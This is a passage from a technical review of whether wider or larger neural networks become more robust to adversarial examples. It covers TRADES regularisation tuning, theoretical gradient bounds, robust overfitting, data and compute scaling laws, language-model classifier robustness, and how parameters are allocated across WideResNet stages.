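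They trained 34-layer WideResNets on CIFAR-10 with TRADES and tested them with 20-step PGD. The table gives percentages averaged over three runs. The first three rows use λ = 6, the value from the original TRADES experiments, and the last three use the λ that gave each network its highest robust accuracy.

| Widening factor | λ | Standard accuracy | Stability | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
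| 1 | 6 | 76.26 | 69.33 | 47.81 |
| 5 | 6 | 84.44 | 68.27 | 54.45 |
| 10 | 6 | 84.90 | 67.25 | 54.18 |
| 1 | 9 | 73.78 | 71.92 | 48.01 |
| 5 | 12 | 81.59 | 72.00 | 55.61 |
| 10 | 18 | 82.21 | 72.04 | 56.43 |

At λ = 6, standard accuracy rose with width, while stability fell. Robust accuracy rose by 6.6 points from width 1 to width 5, then fell by 0.3 points from width 5 to width 10. That fall is smaller than the variation between runs, so robust accuracy stopped rising but probably did not decline.

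The same figures also give the share of pictures with each combination of right or wrong and stable or unstable predictions, shown here for λ = 6.

| Answer | Width 1 | Width 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Right and stable (robust) | 47.81% | 54.18% |
| Right but unstable | 28.45% | 30.72% |
| Wrong but stable | 21.52% | 13.07% |
| Wrong and unstable | 2.22% | 2.03% |

The wide network had a larger number of stable right answers than the narrow one. Its overall stability was lower only because it had far fewer stable wrong answers.

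About nine in ten wrong answers counted as stable, compared with fewer than two-thirds of the right ones. This is surprising, since one would expect misclassified pictures to lie close to a decision boundary. The attack may explain it, because PGD normally raises the loss on the correct label, which need not move a picture from one wrong class to another. If Wu and colleagues used the same attack to measure stability, correcting an error would usually lower the measured stability, even if the network became no easier to fool.

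This effect is large enough to explain the whole drop in stability from width 1 to width 10. If right and wrong answers had each been as stable at width 10 as at width 1, the higher accuracy alone would have lowered overall stability to 66.9%, slightly below the measured 67.25%.

The explanation works less well for Mądry's objective (λ = 1 in Wu and colleagues' general form), where the share of correct answers that were stable fell from 62.1% at width 1 to 58.5% at width 10. Some of that fall may come from difficult images that only the wider network classified correctly, but it could also be a real loss of stability.

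### Wider networks need a larger λ

Raising λ increased stability in every network but reduced standard accuracy. Wu and colleagues therefore argue that the real trade-off is between standard accuracy and stability, and that robust accuracy depends on the balance between them.

Raising λ from 6 to 21 lowered standard accuracy by 7.3 points at width 1 but only 3.2 points at width 10, while stability rose by 5.8 and 4.9 points respectively. We would expect this if the wide network had spare capacity. At each network's best value of λ, all three had a stability of about 72%, and the wider ones were more robust because they were more accurate.

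The effect was larger with Mądry's objective. At width 10, raising λ from 1 to 2 increased robust accuracy from 50.12% to 55.78%, while standard accuracy barely changed (85.62% and 85.41%). Wu and colleagues' result suggests that a WRN-34-10 trained with the ordinary form of this objective could be considerably more robust on CIFAR-10 if λ were larger. Retraining a single layer of such a network with RiFT produced only a small gain, which had seemed to suggest that the network had little spare capacity.

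Even with a well-chosen λ, the gains from extra width shrank quickly. Under TRADES, going from width 1 to width 5 added 7.6 points of robust accuracy, but going from width 5 to width 10 added 0.8 points, even though it roughly quadrupled the number of parameters.

### Results under other attacks

Wu and colleagues repeated some of the tests with three other attacks. C&W reduces the gap between the network's score for the correct class and its highest score for any other class. The other two, FAB and Square Attack, are also part of AutoAttack. The table gives robust accuracy (%) on CIFAR-10.

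| Attack | Width 5, λ = 6 | Width 10, λ = 6 | Width 10, λ = 18 |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 54.50 | 54.23 | 56.29 |
| C&W | 53.14 | 54.02 | 54.57 |
| FAB | 52.13 | 52.68 | 54.06 |
| Square | 56.79 | 57.64 | 58.04 |

At λ = 6, the wider network was behind only under PGD. Raising λ gave a gain of about two points under PGD, but only 0.4 to 1.4 points under the other attacks. On CIFAR-100, the wider network was again behind only under PGD at λ = 6. Raising λ from 6 to 18 at width 10 increased robust accuracy there from 30.48% to 32.98% under PGD, and from 27.00% to 28.78% under FAB. A larger λ therefore seems to help wide networks, but PGD probably exaggerates how much.

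The best λ also depends on the architecture and training method. For a wide DenseNet on CIFAR-10, the best λ was 12, but the three values tested gave PGD results within 0.4 points of one another. For a WRN-34-10 trained with AWP, the best λ was also 12, and λ = 18 gave lower robust accuracy than the usual λ = 6.

### Adjusting λ automatically

Testing six values of λ on a WRN-34-10 took 192 hours of GPU time. To avoid this, Wu and colleagues developed width adjusted regularisation (WAR), which tunes a narrow network and transfers the balance it finds to a wider one:

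1. Find the best λ for a narrow network by trial.
2. At the end of its training, record ζ, the ratio of its ordinary loss to the rise in loss under attack.
3. While training the wide network, adjust λ to keep the same ratio close to ζ.

If r is the wide network's current ratio, each adjustment is

$$\lambda_{\mathrm{new}} = \max\left(\lambda_{\mathrm{old}} + 0.1\,(\zeta - r),\; 0\right)$$

The narrow network had half the base width and a ratio of ζ = 30. If a wide network's ratio is only 25, its loss rises too much under attack relative to its ordinary loss, so λ increases by 0.5.

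For WRN-34-10, WAR set λ to 16.43 and the network reached a robust accuracy of 56.46%, almost the same as with manual tuning. WAR took 50 GPU hours, including 18 for the narrow network. Under AutoAttack, the network scored 54.73%, compared with 53.08% for the original TRADES network. Part of that gain may come from a different learning-rate schedule, which Wu and colleagues chose to reduce overfitting.

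With WAR and extra unlabelled training images, robust accuracy under AutoAttack rose from 60.02% for WRN-28-10 to 61.84% for WRN-28-20, which is twice as wide. So extra width still helped in a very large network when λ was adjusted for width and there was more training data.

### The bound on the gradient

Wu and colleagues looked for the cause of lower stability in the network's local Lipschitz constant, the steepest slope of the loss within the perturbation budget. The rise in loss under attack can be no more than ε times this slope. For a fully connected ReLU network with H layers of m units, they proved that under an ℓ2 attack

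$$\|\nabla_x L\|_2 = O(\sqrt{mH})$$

so doubling either the width or the depth raises the limit by about 41%.

The proof uses the fact that a ReLU network is linear around almost any given input, because each unit either passes on its total input or outputs zero. The gradient is then a product of the weight matrices, with the inactive units set to zero. At the random starting weights, this product is at most of order √(mH). Training and the perturbation can add at most

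$$O\left(\left(\tfrac{R}{\sqrt m}+\epsilon\right)^{1/3} H^2\sqrt{m\log m}\right)$$

where R/√m is the furthest that the weights of any layer may move. Both limits come from Gao, Cai and colleagues (2019), in *Convergence of Adversarial Training in Overparametrized Neural Networks*. They used neural tangent kernel theory, which describes very wide networks whose weights barely move during training. Their own conclusions favour large networks, since they proved that adversarial training succeeds at sufficient width and that fitting data robustly takes more capacity.

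The bound rests on strong assumptions. The first and last layers keep their starting weights, and the other layers stay close to theirs. The sum R/√m + ε must also be below a small constant divided by H⁶(log m)³. For four layers of 1,000 units, this limit is less than about a millionth, while the usual CIFAR-10 budget allows a combined change to the input of up to 1.7.

More importantly, an upper bound doesn't show that the gradient grows with width. A gradient that stayed the same at every width, or even shrank, would also satisfy it. Dirksen, Finke and colleagues (2025), in *Optimal estimates for the $\ell^p$-Lipschitz constants of deep random ReLU neural networks*, proved upper and lower bounds that match up to a constant factor. For a random ReLU network without biases, with d inputs and L hidden layers, the ℓ2 Lipschitz constant is of order

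$$\sqrt{d\,\ln(eL)}$$

The formula does not depend on width, and going from 10 to 40 layers raises its value by only about 19%. The √(mH) bound is therefore far too high for very wide networks at their starting weights. However, the result requires millions of units per layer for CIFAR-10-sized inputs and does not cover trained networks.

Wu and colleagues' measurements are better evidence than their bound. During TRADES training, the largest loss gradient they recorded over the ten steps of each attack was generally higher in wider networks. The robustness penalty was also higher at width 10 than at width 1.

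Even so, a larger gradient does not necessarily let an attacker change more answers. Doubling all of a network's outputs doubles their gradients without changing any predicted class. *The Price of Robustness* (von Berg, Fono and colleagues, 2026) therefore measured stability as the average distance from an input to the nearest point with a different predicted class. It proved a version of the law of robustness for this distance. If a classifier with p parameters fits n noisy examples in d dimensions, the average distance is at most of order √(p/(nd)). This limit doubles when width doubles, since p grows with the square of width. It is again only an upper bound, but the distance did increase with width in the paper's experiments on MNIST and CIFAR-10.

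### Depth and starting weights

Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Robustness in deep learning*, a different group from the one that developed RiFT, obtained a bound that first rises with width and then falls. They also use the term "perturbation stability", but for the average change in output under small random perturbations, so a higher value means a less stable network. For a network with L layers of m units, d inputs and o outputs, and starting weights drawn with the common He scheme, the average change per unit of perturbation is at most of order

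$$\sqrt{\frac{L^3 m}{d}}\;e^{-m/L^3} + \sqrt{\frac{o}{d}}$$

The first term peaks at m = L³/2, which is 500 units for ten layers. Extra width beyond that point shrinks this term towards zero, lowering the bound until only the second term remains.

With He initialization, greater depth raises the bound. With LeCun initialization, which draws smaller weights, the bound has an additional factor of about 0.71 for each layer after the second, so greater depth lowers it. But the smaller weights also shrink the signal at every layer, which makes deep networks hard to train. The decrease in the bound may therefore partly reflect smaller outputs.

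Zhu, Liu and colleagues tested these predictions on MNIST with fully connected networks of 2 to 10 layers and 16 to 16,384 units per layer. At every depth, the average change rose and then fell as width increased. Greater depth had opposite effects under the two schemes. In two-layer networks with much smaller starting weights, which move a long way during training, the average change fell with width without rising first.

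These experiments used ordinary training and random perturbations. With MNIST's 784 pixels, a typical random perturbation changes a linear output about 1/28 as much as the worst perturbation of the same size. The results are therefore weak evidence about whether adversarial training makes wide networks less stable under deliberate attack.

Depth can also reduce stability regardless of width. *On Lipschitz Explosion in Deep Neural Networks with Normalization* (2026) constructs networks two units wide whose Lipschitz constant grows exponentially with depth, then widens them with extra units that leave the construction unchanged. The same growth is therefore possible at any width, although training may not produce such weights.

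### How adversarial training changes capacity

*Adversarial Training from Mean Field Perspective* (Kumano, Kera and Yamasaki, 2023) uses mean-field theory to study adversarial training. The theory treats the signals in a very wide random network as draws from a bell curve, so their typical size can be calculated. The paper finds that adversarial training shrinks the weights, and does so more slowly in wider networks.

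They measured capacity with the Fisher–Rao norm, which depends on how strongly the outputs respond when all the weights grow by the same proportion. For a network without shortcuts, with L layers of N units, its expected value after training time t is proportional to

$$L\left(1 - \frac{cL}{N}\,t\right)$$

where c depends on the perturbation budget and the type of attack. Suppose a 10-layer network with 1,000 units per layer has lost 10% of its initial value. A 20-layer network of the same width would have lost 20%, and doubling its width to 2,000 would bring the loss back to 10%. Depth thus provides more capacity at the start but makes it decline faster, while width slows the decline.

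The Fisher–Rao norm measures capacity in a different sense from the number of spare parameters. In a ReLU network without biases, multiplying all the weights by the same factor mainly rescales the outputs, so a lower norm may reflect smaller outputs rather than a narrower range of functions. The theory also covers only the early stages of training.

Kumano and colleagues also fully trained networks with shortcuts and tested them with AutoAttack at ε = 0.1. Each row of the table compares two networks with the same number of trained weights.

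| Trained weights | Units × layers | MNIST | Fashion-MNIST |
|---|---|---|---|
| 312,500 | 250 × 5 / 125 × 20 | 45.8% / 8.7% | 33.1% / 11.0% |
| 1.25 million | 500 × 5 / 250 × 20 | 79.2% / 48.1% | 51.7% / 34.0% |
| 5 million | 1,000 × 5 / 500 × 20 | 89.8% / 73.4% | 67.9% / 50.8% |

The wider, shallower network was much more robust in every comparison. At a fixed width of 1,000 units, increasing the depth from 5 to 20 layers changed robust accuracy by only about two points on MNIST and one on Fashion-MNIST.

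Part of the advantage may come from the networks' design. An untrained random layer first converts the 784 pixel values into as many numbers as the network has units per layer. Networks with 125, 250 or 500 units therefore lose information before the first trained layer, and making them deeper can't restore it. Repeating the comparison with a trained first layer would test width against depth more fairly.

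Greater width also helped networks without shortcut connections to train at all. On MNIST with ε = 0.3, a 20-layer network with 256 units per layer could not fit the training data, while one with 512 units could. In theory, adversarial training shrinks the weights, which makes gradients vanish in deep, narrow networks without shortcuts. The ResNets and WideResNets used in most robustness studies have shortcuts, so they should avoid the problem.

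### Does a failed attack explain the disagreement?

Gupta, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Over-parameterization and Adversarial Robustness in Neural Networks*, reviewed the conflicting results and asked whether faulty attacks had caused them. If PGD fails more often on large networks, those networks will look more robust than they are. The researchers trained fully connected and convolutional networks on MNIST and ResNets on CIFAR-10, each at ten widths, and attacked 1,000 test images with PGD and AutoAttack at a range of budgets.

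The larger networks were more robust under both attacks. Gupta and colleagues also ran six checks for known attack failures, such as uninformative gradients, and found no problem with PGD. Failed attacks are therefore unlikely to explain why larger networks did better in this study.

These results don't contradict Wu and colleagues, because Gupta and colleagues used only ordinary training, which has no robustness penalty and so no λ to set for each width. Gupta and colleagues' networks may also have had little robustness at the perturbation budgets common in adversarial training, like the ordinarily trained CIFAR-10 networks of Mądry and colleagues.

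Gupta and colleagues' gradient measurements also differ from Wu and colleagues'. Gupta's group used sampled inputs to estimate Lipschitz constants and found lower values for the more robust fully connected networks and ResNets, whereas Wu's group found steeper gradients in wider networks. The difference could come from the training method or from the measure, since one study used the slope of the outputs and the other the slope of the loss.

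The type of training cannot explain the whole disagreement, because several studies of adversarial training also found that width helps. Wu and colleagues' networks became much more robust from width 1 to width 5 at every λ they tested with TRADES. The conflict between their results and the view that wider is better appears mainly from width 5 to width 10, with a small λ and under PGD. Most of the remaining disagreement comes from treating stability, gradient size and robust accuracy as the same thing. In theory, width may still do real harm in some models, as Hassani and Javanmard (2022) found for adversarially trained random-feature models.

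A better test of stability would use an attack designed to change the network's prediction, whether right or wrong. Researchers could then compare widths on the pictures that all the networks classify correctly, with λ tuned separately for each width. If the attack still changed the wider networks' predictions more often, their higher accuracy could not be the reason.

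## Is robustness limited by parameters, data or compute?

A network may leave parameters unused because it has too little training data to use them well. This probably explains much of the unused capacity on CIFAR-10. Mądry and colleagues' wide network fitted its adversarially perturbed training images almost perfectly but misclassified more than half of the perturbed test images. Adding parameters alone has narrowed that gap only slowly, while adding training images has narrowed it considerably but required a lot of compute.

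### Robust overfitting

Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020) found in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning* that adversarially trained networks get worse on test data when they train for longer, which rarely happens with ordinary networks. They saw this on four datasets. Their CIFAR-10 network was most robust on test images shortly after the first learning rate cut, halfway through training. After that, its robust accuracy kept rising on the training images but fell on the test images. The table gives robust accuracy (%) under PGD.

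| Dataset | Budget | Best point | End of training | Share lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 8/255 | 61.0 | 54.4 | 11% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 56.8 | 48.6 | 14% |
| CIFAR-100 | 8/255 | 28.1 | 21.4 | 24% |
| ImageNet | 4/255 | 37.3 | 14.5 | 61% |

Harder tasks should leave less spare capacity, so if spare capacity caused robust overfitting, we would expect less overfitting on them. The shares in the last column instead show more overfitting on harder tasks. The comparison is rough, however, because the networks differed between datasets and the final ImageNet figure varied by almost nine points.

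Stopping training at the best point was as good as any other remedy that used only the original data. It raised robust accuracy with Mądry's objective to 56.8% on CIFAR-10, compared with 55.0% for TRADES under the same attack. Wu and colleagues reached a similar accuracy with Mądry's objective by doubling λ, so the two gains may overlap. Choosing the stopping point does not require the test set. With 1,000 training images held out for validation, a ResNet-18 came within 0.2 points of its best robust accuracy.

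Rice and colleagues also varied the width of 28-layer WideResNets. Doubling the widening factor from 10 to 20 raised the best robust accuracy from 56.8% to 58.2% and the final robust accuracy from 48.6% to 51.2%, so the wider network overfitted slightly less. As width increased, final robust accuracy rose, fell, then rose again beyond a widening factor of about 5, a pattern called double descent. Longer training and more parameters both let a network fit its training data more closely, but in these experiments only longer training did lasting harm to robust accuracy.

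### Why robust learning needs more data

Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, proved that a dataset can be large enough for ordinary accuracy but far too small for robust accuracy. In their model, every input has d coordinates, and each coordinate is a mean of +1 or −1 plus Gaussian noise. The signs of the means flip with the label, and the learner has to infer the pattern of signs from examples.

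Suppose d is 10,000 and the noise has a standard deviation of 5. A learner with a single example can use that example as its weights. It multiplies each coordinate of a new input by the matching coordinate of the example and adds up the products. The total averages 10,000 in the direction of the correct label, with a standard deviation of about 2,600, so it almost always has the right sign.

An attacker who can change each coordinate by 0.25 can shift the total by 0.25 times the sum of the absolute weights. That sum is about 40,700, mostly because of noise in the single example, so the shift is about 10,200, which is enough to cancel the signal. If the learner averages 25 examples, the noise in the weights falls to 1 and their absolute sum to about 11,700. The attacker can then shift the total by only about 2,900, so the classifier is robust.

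In this model, one example is generally enough for 99% standard accuracy, while 99% robust accuracy takes on the order of ε²√d examples. Schmidt and colleagues also proved that no learning method can succeed with fewer than about ε²√d/log d examples. This bound applies to networks of any size, so adding parameters cannot help when the number of examples is the limit.

How much extra data a real task needs for robustness depends on its data distribution. If each input coordinate is either +1 or −1, as in Nakkiran's rounding example, a classifier that rounds its input needs no more examples for robustness than for ordinary accuracy. On MNIST, where most pixels are nearly black or white, Schmidt and colleagues replaced the network's first layer with fixed thresholds. The modified network had less capacity but reached good robust accuracy with far fewer training images. The same change made no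 significant difference on CIFAR-10. The survey *It Is All About Data* (2023) also describes the gap between the data needed for ordinary and robust accuracy as dependent on the distribution.

The experiments on real images agree with the theory. On SVHN, which has over 600,000 training images, standard accuracy levelled off long before robust accuracy did as the amount of training data increased. Schmidt and colleagues used the best network size they had tried for each amount of data, so a poor choice of size is unlikely to explain the difference.

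### A model in which extra parameters hurt

Extra parameters can even do harm, at least in the simple networks that Hassani and Javanmard (2022), in *The curse of overparametrization in adversarial training*, analysed. Their network has one hidden layer of N units:

$$f(x) = \sum_{j=1}^{N} \theta_j\,\sigma(w_j \cdot x)$$

The directions w are random and fixed, and training sets only the output weights θ, so this is a random-features model. The correct output is a linear function β · x of the d inputs, plus noise, where β has length 1. The network trains adversarially on n examples, and the attacker can move each input by an ℓ2 distance of ε. Hassani and Javanmard let N, n and d grow in fixed proportions and derived an exact formula for the squared error under attack. Simulations with 100 inputs and 300 examples matched the formula closely.

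Without an attack, the error peaks when there are as many units as examples and then falls, reaching its lowest value with infinitely many units. An attack changes this:

- With three examples per input dimension, no label noise and ε up to 0.5, the error is lowest at a finite number of units, somewhat above the number of examples. Beyond that point, more units make it worse.
- With 100 or more examples per dimension and ε = 0.1, the error can rise with the number of units over the whole range.
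- With ε of 1 or more, the trained network does worse at every size than one that always outputs zero.

The last result partly reflects how strong the attack is. At ε = 1 the attacker can shift the output of the true rule, β · x, by 1, so even without label noise the true rule has an average squared error of 1, the same as always predicting zero.

Hassani and Javanmard suggest that a smaller network may be more robust because it does not fit the training data exactly and can respond less steeply to its input. This probably does not carry over to deep networks. Their random-features model cannot adapt its hidden layer, while Rice and colleagues' WideResNets, which train every layer, gained robustness up to the largest width tested. Shi, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Can overfitted deep neural networks in adversarial training generalize?*, also proved that some over-parameterised deep networks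 fit attacked training data almost perfectly and still classify new attacked data well, under conditions on the quality of the data, the separation of the classes and the size of the perturbation. The proof constructs these networks by hand, so it does not show whether adversarial training would find them.

### Adding real and generated pictures

Rice and colleagues tested the effect of more data by adding 500,000 unlabelled photographs, which they labelled with an ordinary classifier. The table gives the best robust accuracy (%) on CIFAR-10 under PGD. Rice and colleagues quote the bottom-right figure from Carmon and colleagues, so the attack may differ.

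| Network | CIFAR-10 only | With 500,000 extra pictures |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 53.3 | 59.8 |
| WideResNet | 56.8 | 61.5 |

The extra images added 6.5 points to the small network and 4.7 to the large one. Using the larger network added 3.5 points without the extra images and 1.7 with them. A ResNet-18 with more data therefore beat a WideResNet without it, but the comparison is uneven because the data grew elevenfold and the parameters only about threefold. The small network also gained more from the extra data, which doesn't support the idea that large networks have spare capacity that more data would fill.

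Later work replaced the photographs with generated images. By 2023, the most robust CIFAR-10 networks were trained on as many as 50 million images generated by diffusion models, and a WRN-70-16 had reached 70.69% accuracy under AutoAttack. A year later, a network trained on 300 million generated images and no real ones reached 71.7%.

Generators of this kind normally learn from the same 50,000 CIFAR-10 photographs, so their output should contain little new information. If so, those photographs were already enough, in the sense of Schmidt and colleagues' proof, at least for robust accuracy of around 70%. Ordinary adversarial training could not extract the information it needed from them, but training on millions of generated variations could.

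### A scaling law for robustness

Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, measured how far data and parameters can substitute for each other. They trained eight WideResNets with 6 to 316 million parameters on 5 to 100 million generated pictures, and fitted the test loss L with

$$L = \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}} + E$$

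where N is the number of parameters and D the number of pictures. The loss is the TRADES loss with λ = 5. For a perfect generator, A = 6.69, α = 0.24, B = 9.89, β = 0.23 and E = 0.48. Worse generators raise E, the loss that no amount of size or data removes, and lower B, so extra pictures help less.

The table applies the law to a network the size of WRN-34-10 (46 million parameters) and to one twice as wide, using the best generator in the study. A separate linear fit by Bartoldson and colleagues converts loss into robust accuracy under PGD.

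| Parameters | Pictures | A/N^α | B/D^β | Predicted robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 46 million | 5 million | 0.097 | 0.217 | 60.2% |
| 184 million | 5 million | 0.069 | 0.217 | 62.2% |
| 46 million | 100 million | 0.097 | 0.109 | 68.3% |
| 184 million | 100 million | 0.069 | 0.109 | 70.3% |

With 5 million pictures, the data term is more than twice the size term, so data limits robustness more than model size does. Yet quadrupling the parameters adds about two points whether there are 5 million pictures or 100 million. This follows from the formula, which adds the two terms and so cannot represent a case where extra parameters are useless without enough data.

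Bartoldson and colleagues' fit excludes networks of under 100 million parameters trained on more than 10 million high-quality images, because their loss was higher than the law predicts. The 68.3% in the table may be too optimistic for the same reason. The excluded results suggest that network size and data do interact. Small networks evidently could not make full use of the largest datasets, so extra capacity probably matters more when data is plentiful.

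The law also can't be used to separate the effect of new pictures from that of longer training, since the networks saw almost every picture only once. Rice and colleagues found that longer training on the same pictures made robustness worse, which suggests that the pictures have to be new for longer training to help.

### Balancing size and data

Both more parameters and more pictures cost compute. An adversarial training step with ten-step PGD and TRADES takes about 27 times as much computation as classifying the same pictures once, compared with 3 times for an ordinary step. In these experiments, total cost was close to 7,822 × N × D arithmetic operations. Minimising the loss for a fixed cost C gives

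$$N \propto C^{\,0.49}, \qquad D \propto C^{\,0.51}$$

so with ten times the compute, both the network and the dataset should grow about threefold. Two other ways of fitting the data put the exponent for size at 0.47 and 0.56. With the best generator, the fitted constants imply roughly three pictures per parameter. A WRN-34-10 trained on the original CIFAR-10 has about a thousandth of a picture per parameter, although it sees each one many times.

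By this standard, the WRN-70-16 that held the earlier record was too large for the compute used to train it. Bartoldson and colleagues used the same compute to train a WRN-82-8, with 79 million parameters instead of 267 million, on more images. It reached 71.59% accuracy under AutoAttack, 0.9 points higher. The larger network's extra 188 million parameters brought no benefit at that level of compute, because training on more images was a better use of it. Pruning the larger network might still have shown that most of those parameters were in use.

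The balance does not have to be exact. A network half the optimal size can reach the same loss with about 10% more training compute, and it takes less compute to run afterwards.

### A ceiling near 90%

With more compute, Bartoldson and colleagues reached 73.71% under AutoAttack, the highest CIFAR-10 result at the time. Their network was a WRN-94-16 with 366 million parameters, trained on 500 million images. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* still listed it first in 2026. Further scaling looks impractical. The law predicts that, even with an unlimited network and unlimited data, robust accuracy levels off at about 90% with a perfect generator and about 84% with the best generator in the study. Getting close to 90% would take about 10³⁰ operations, compared with a little over 10²¹ for the record network.

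A forecast that far beyond the data deserves little confidence on its own, but a small experiment with people gave a similar limit. Three members of the research team tried to label the 2,629 attacked pictures that the best network had misclassified. Their average accuracy on the full set of attacked pictures was 90.46%, assuming they would have labelled all the others correctly. Some perturbations had turned a picture into a convincing example of another class. Bartoldson and colleagues judged 727 of the pictures invalid, and excluding them raised the network's robust accuracy to 79.49%. Some of the errors that seem to show a lack of capacity or data therefore come from invalid test pictures.

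That still leaves a wide gap between networks and people. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli, 2026) studied the images that a network confidently assigns to one class, found by starting from random noise and following the gradient. For an ordinarily trained WRN-28-10, these images varied in about 3,060 of the 3,072 possible dimensions, while natural pictures of one class varied in only about 10 by the same measure. Across 18 networks, the images varied in fewer dimensions when the network was more robust, but even for the most robust they usually varied in far more dimensions than natural pictures do. The study did not vary network size systematically, so it shows how far robust training still falls short but not whether parameters, data or compute is the limit.

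### Size and data in general vision models

Outside adversarial training, model size seems to matter more for robustness than the amount of data. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues, 2025) tested 36 vision models trained on 1.2 million to 22 billion images. The attack success rate, which is the share of correctly classified images that an attack causes a model to get wrong, was 13.4 percentage points lower for each tenfold increase in parameters and 3.2 points lower for each tenfold increase in data.

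These figures are weak evidence about adversarially trained networks. The images were altered with geometric masks, visual corruptions, changes of artistic style and the like, and these alterations had no size limit and weren't tailored to a model's gradient. Larger models had also usually been trained on more data (the correlation was 0.59), so the figures for model size and data each include part of the other's effect. Data quality mattered too, since the most robust model, DINOv2-G, slightly outperformed models trained on about 155 times as many images. The results show that larger models tend to be more robust to altered images, but not whether they use all their parameters.

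### Language models

Language models come in families that differ mainly in size, which makes the effect of parameters easier to isolate. Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, turned Pythia models, all trained on the same text, into text classifiers with 7.6 million to 11.6 billion parameters. The main attack, GCG, appends ten tokens to a text, using gradients to choose tokens that make the classifier mislabel it.

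Before adversarial training, larger models were not always more robust. On film reviews, the attack succeeded almost every time against the smallest model and less than 20% of the time against the largest. But on spam detection, a model with 6.7 billion parameters was easier to attack than one with 124 million, and when the task was to compare the lengths of two words, size made no difference.

Howe and colleagues then trained the classifiers in rounds. In each round, they attacked 200 new examples, added them to a pool and trained on a mixture of attacked and unaltered texts. Larger models needed fewer rounds to reach the same robustness, but more total compute. They also resisted the attack better than smaller models when the added tokens came near the end of the text instead of at the very end. No model reliably resisted tokens placed at the beginning.

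Canale (2026), in *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws*, quantified this in a preregistered reanalysis of the same data. He measured the training compute needed to reduce GCG's success rate on spam to 10% for eight models of up to 2.6 billion parameters. The compute grew as N^0.60, where N is the number of parameters, with a 95% interval of 0.42 to 0.78 for the exponent. A model ten times larger therefore needed about four times the compute, but only 38% as many training examples. The exponents for three other tasks were between 0.35 and 0.49.

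The true exponent may be higher. Howe and colleagues gave the smallest model 60 rounds and the largest 5, and strengthened the attack more gradually for small models, which probably made small models appear to need more compute to become robust. Four small models shared one recipe, but their exponent of 0.25 has an interval from −0.37 to 0.87, too wide to show whether the true exponent is higher. The result also depends on the training attack. When the classifiers trained against random tokens instead of GCG, no model reached the target.

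Even the smallest spam classifier reached the target with GCG training, so 7.6 million parameters were enough for this narrow kind of robustness. Nearly all the parameters of the largest models were therefore unnecessary for reaching the target. They still reduced the number of attacked examples needed for training, perhaps because larger models had learned more useful features from the original text. Neither study removed or froze any parameters, so it is unknown how many the robust classifiers used.

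## Where in the network should the parameters go?

A standard WideResNet has about three-quarters of its parameters in its last stage, and on CIFAR-10 most of them seem unnecessary. Huang, Wang and colleagues found that making this stage much smaller slightly improved robustness (*Exploring Architectural Ingredients of Adversarially Robust Deep Neural Networks*, 2021). Later studies also favoured deeper, narrower networks. The robustness gains under AutoAttack are usually only a point or two, but the networks use far fewer parameters.

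### Parameters and computation by stage

The table gives the sizes of WRN-34-10's three stages, calculated from the dimensions of the layers.

| Stage | Feature map | Channels | Parameters | Share of parameters | Operations per picture |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 32 × 32 | 160 | 2.1 million | 5% | 2.1 billion |
| 2 | 16 × 16 | 320 | 8.8 million | 19% | 2.3 billion |
| 3 | 8 × 8 | 640 | 35.2 million | 76% | 2.3 billion |

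A filter uses each of its weights once at every position of the feature map. A weight in the first stage therefore takes 1,024 operations per image, and one in the last stage takes 64. The three stages require about the same amount of computation, although the last has 17 times as many parameters as the first. Moving parameters from the last stage to the earlier ones makes the network slower without changing its total number of parameters.

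### Searching over depth and width

Huang and colleagues trained WideResNets with 1, 3, 5, 7 or 9 blocks in each of three stages, 125 combinations in all. They used Mądry's objective on CIFAR-10 and ranked the networks by robust accuracy under 20-step PGD. The standard arrangement, with five blocks in every stage, came 45th. The best network had 9, 7 and 1 blocks and about half as many parameters as the standard one (22.19 million). Some networks with over 80 million parameters were less robust than some with 20 million, and networks of about 20 million differed in robust accuracy by up to six points.

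The five best networks all had only one or three blocks in the last stage. This is unlikely to be chance, since the probability would be about 1% if the depth of that stage made no difference. Ranking so many networks on the test images does inflate the best scores a little.

Next, Huang and colleagues changed the width of one stage at a time. Narrowing either of the first two stages reduced robustness until the widening factor reached 4. Narrowing the last stage improved robustness until the factor reached 4, but narrowing it further to 2 reduced robustness. The best widening factors were therefore 10, 10 and 4, which shrink the last stage from 35.2 to 6.1 million parameters. This removes 63% of the network's parameters but only about 28% of its computation.

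They then scaled all three widths together.

| Widening factors | Parameters | Standard accuracy | Robust accuracy, PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5, 2.5, 1 | 1.07 million | 80.61% | 50.90% |
| 5, 5, 2 | 4.27 million | 84.31% | 54.07% |
| 10, 10, 4 | 17.05 million | 87.00% | 54.99% |
| 15, 15, 6 | 38.33 million | 87.68% | 55.33% |
| 20, 20, 8 | 68.12 million | 88.12% | 55.35% |

WRN-34-10 reached about 52%, so the network with 4.27 million parameters was more robust at less than a tenth of the size. Multiplying the smaller network's parameters by 16 added only 1.3 points.

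Removing the last stage completely left about 10.9 million parameters and made the network two points less robust than WRN-34-10. Adding back a single block with a widening factor of 2, which has about 0.6 million parameters, was enough to match WRN-34-10's robustness again. The network evidently needs a last stage, but that stage can have far fewer than 35 million parameters.

### How large is the gain?

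Huang and colleagues compared the version with widths 20, 20 and 8 (WRN-34-R, 68.1 million parameters) with a standard WRN-34-12 of similar size (66.5 million). The table shows robust accuracy (%) under AutoAttack, and the gains in percentage points under AutoAttack and 20-step PGD. RST is a method that uses unlabelled images, in this case 500,000.

| Dataset | Training | WRN-34-12 | WRN-34-R | Gain, AutoAttack | Gain, PGD |
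|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Mądry's objective | 49.18 | 50.03 | 0.85 | 2.26 |
| CIFAR-10 | TRADES | 51.83 | 53.46 | 1.63 | 1.65 |
| CIFAR-10 | MART | 51.21 | 52.48 | 1.27 | 1.18 |
| CIFAR-10 and extra pictures | RST | 60.96 | 61.56 | 0.60 | 0.95 |
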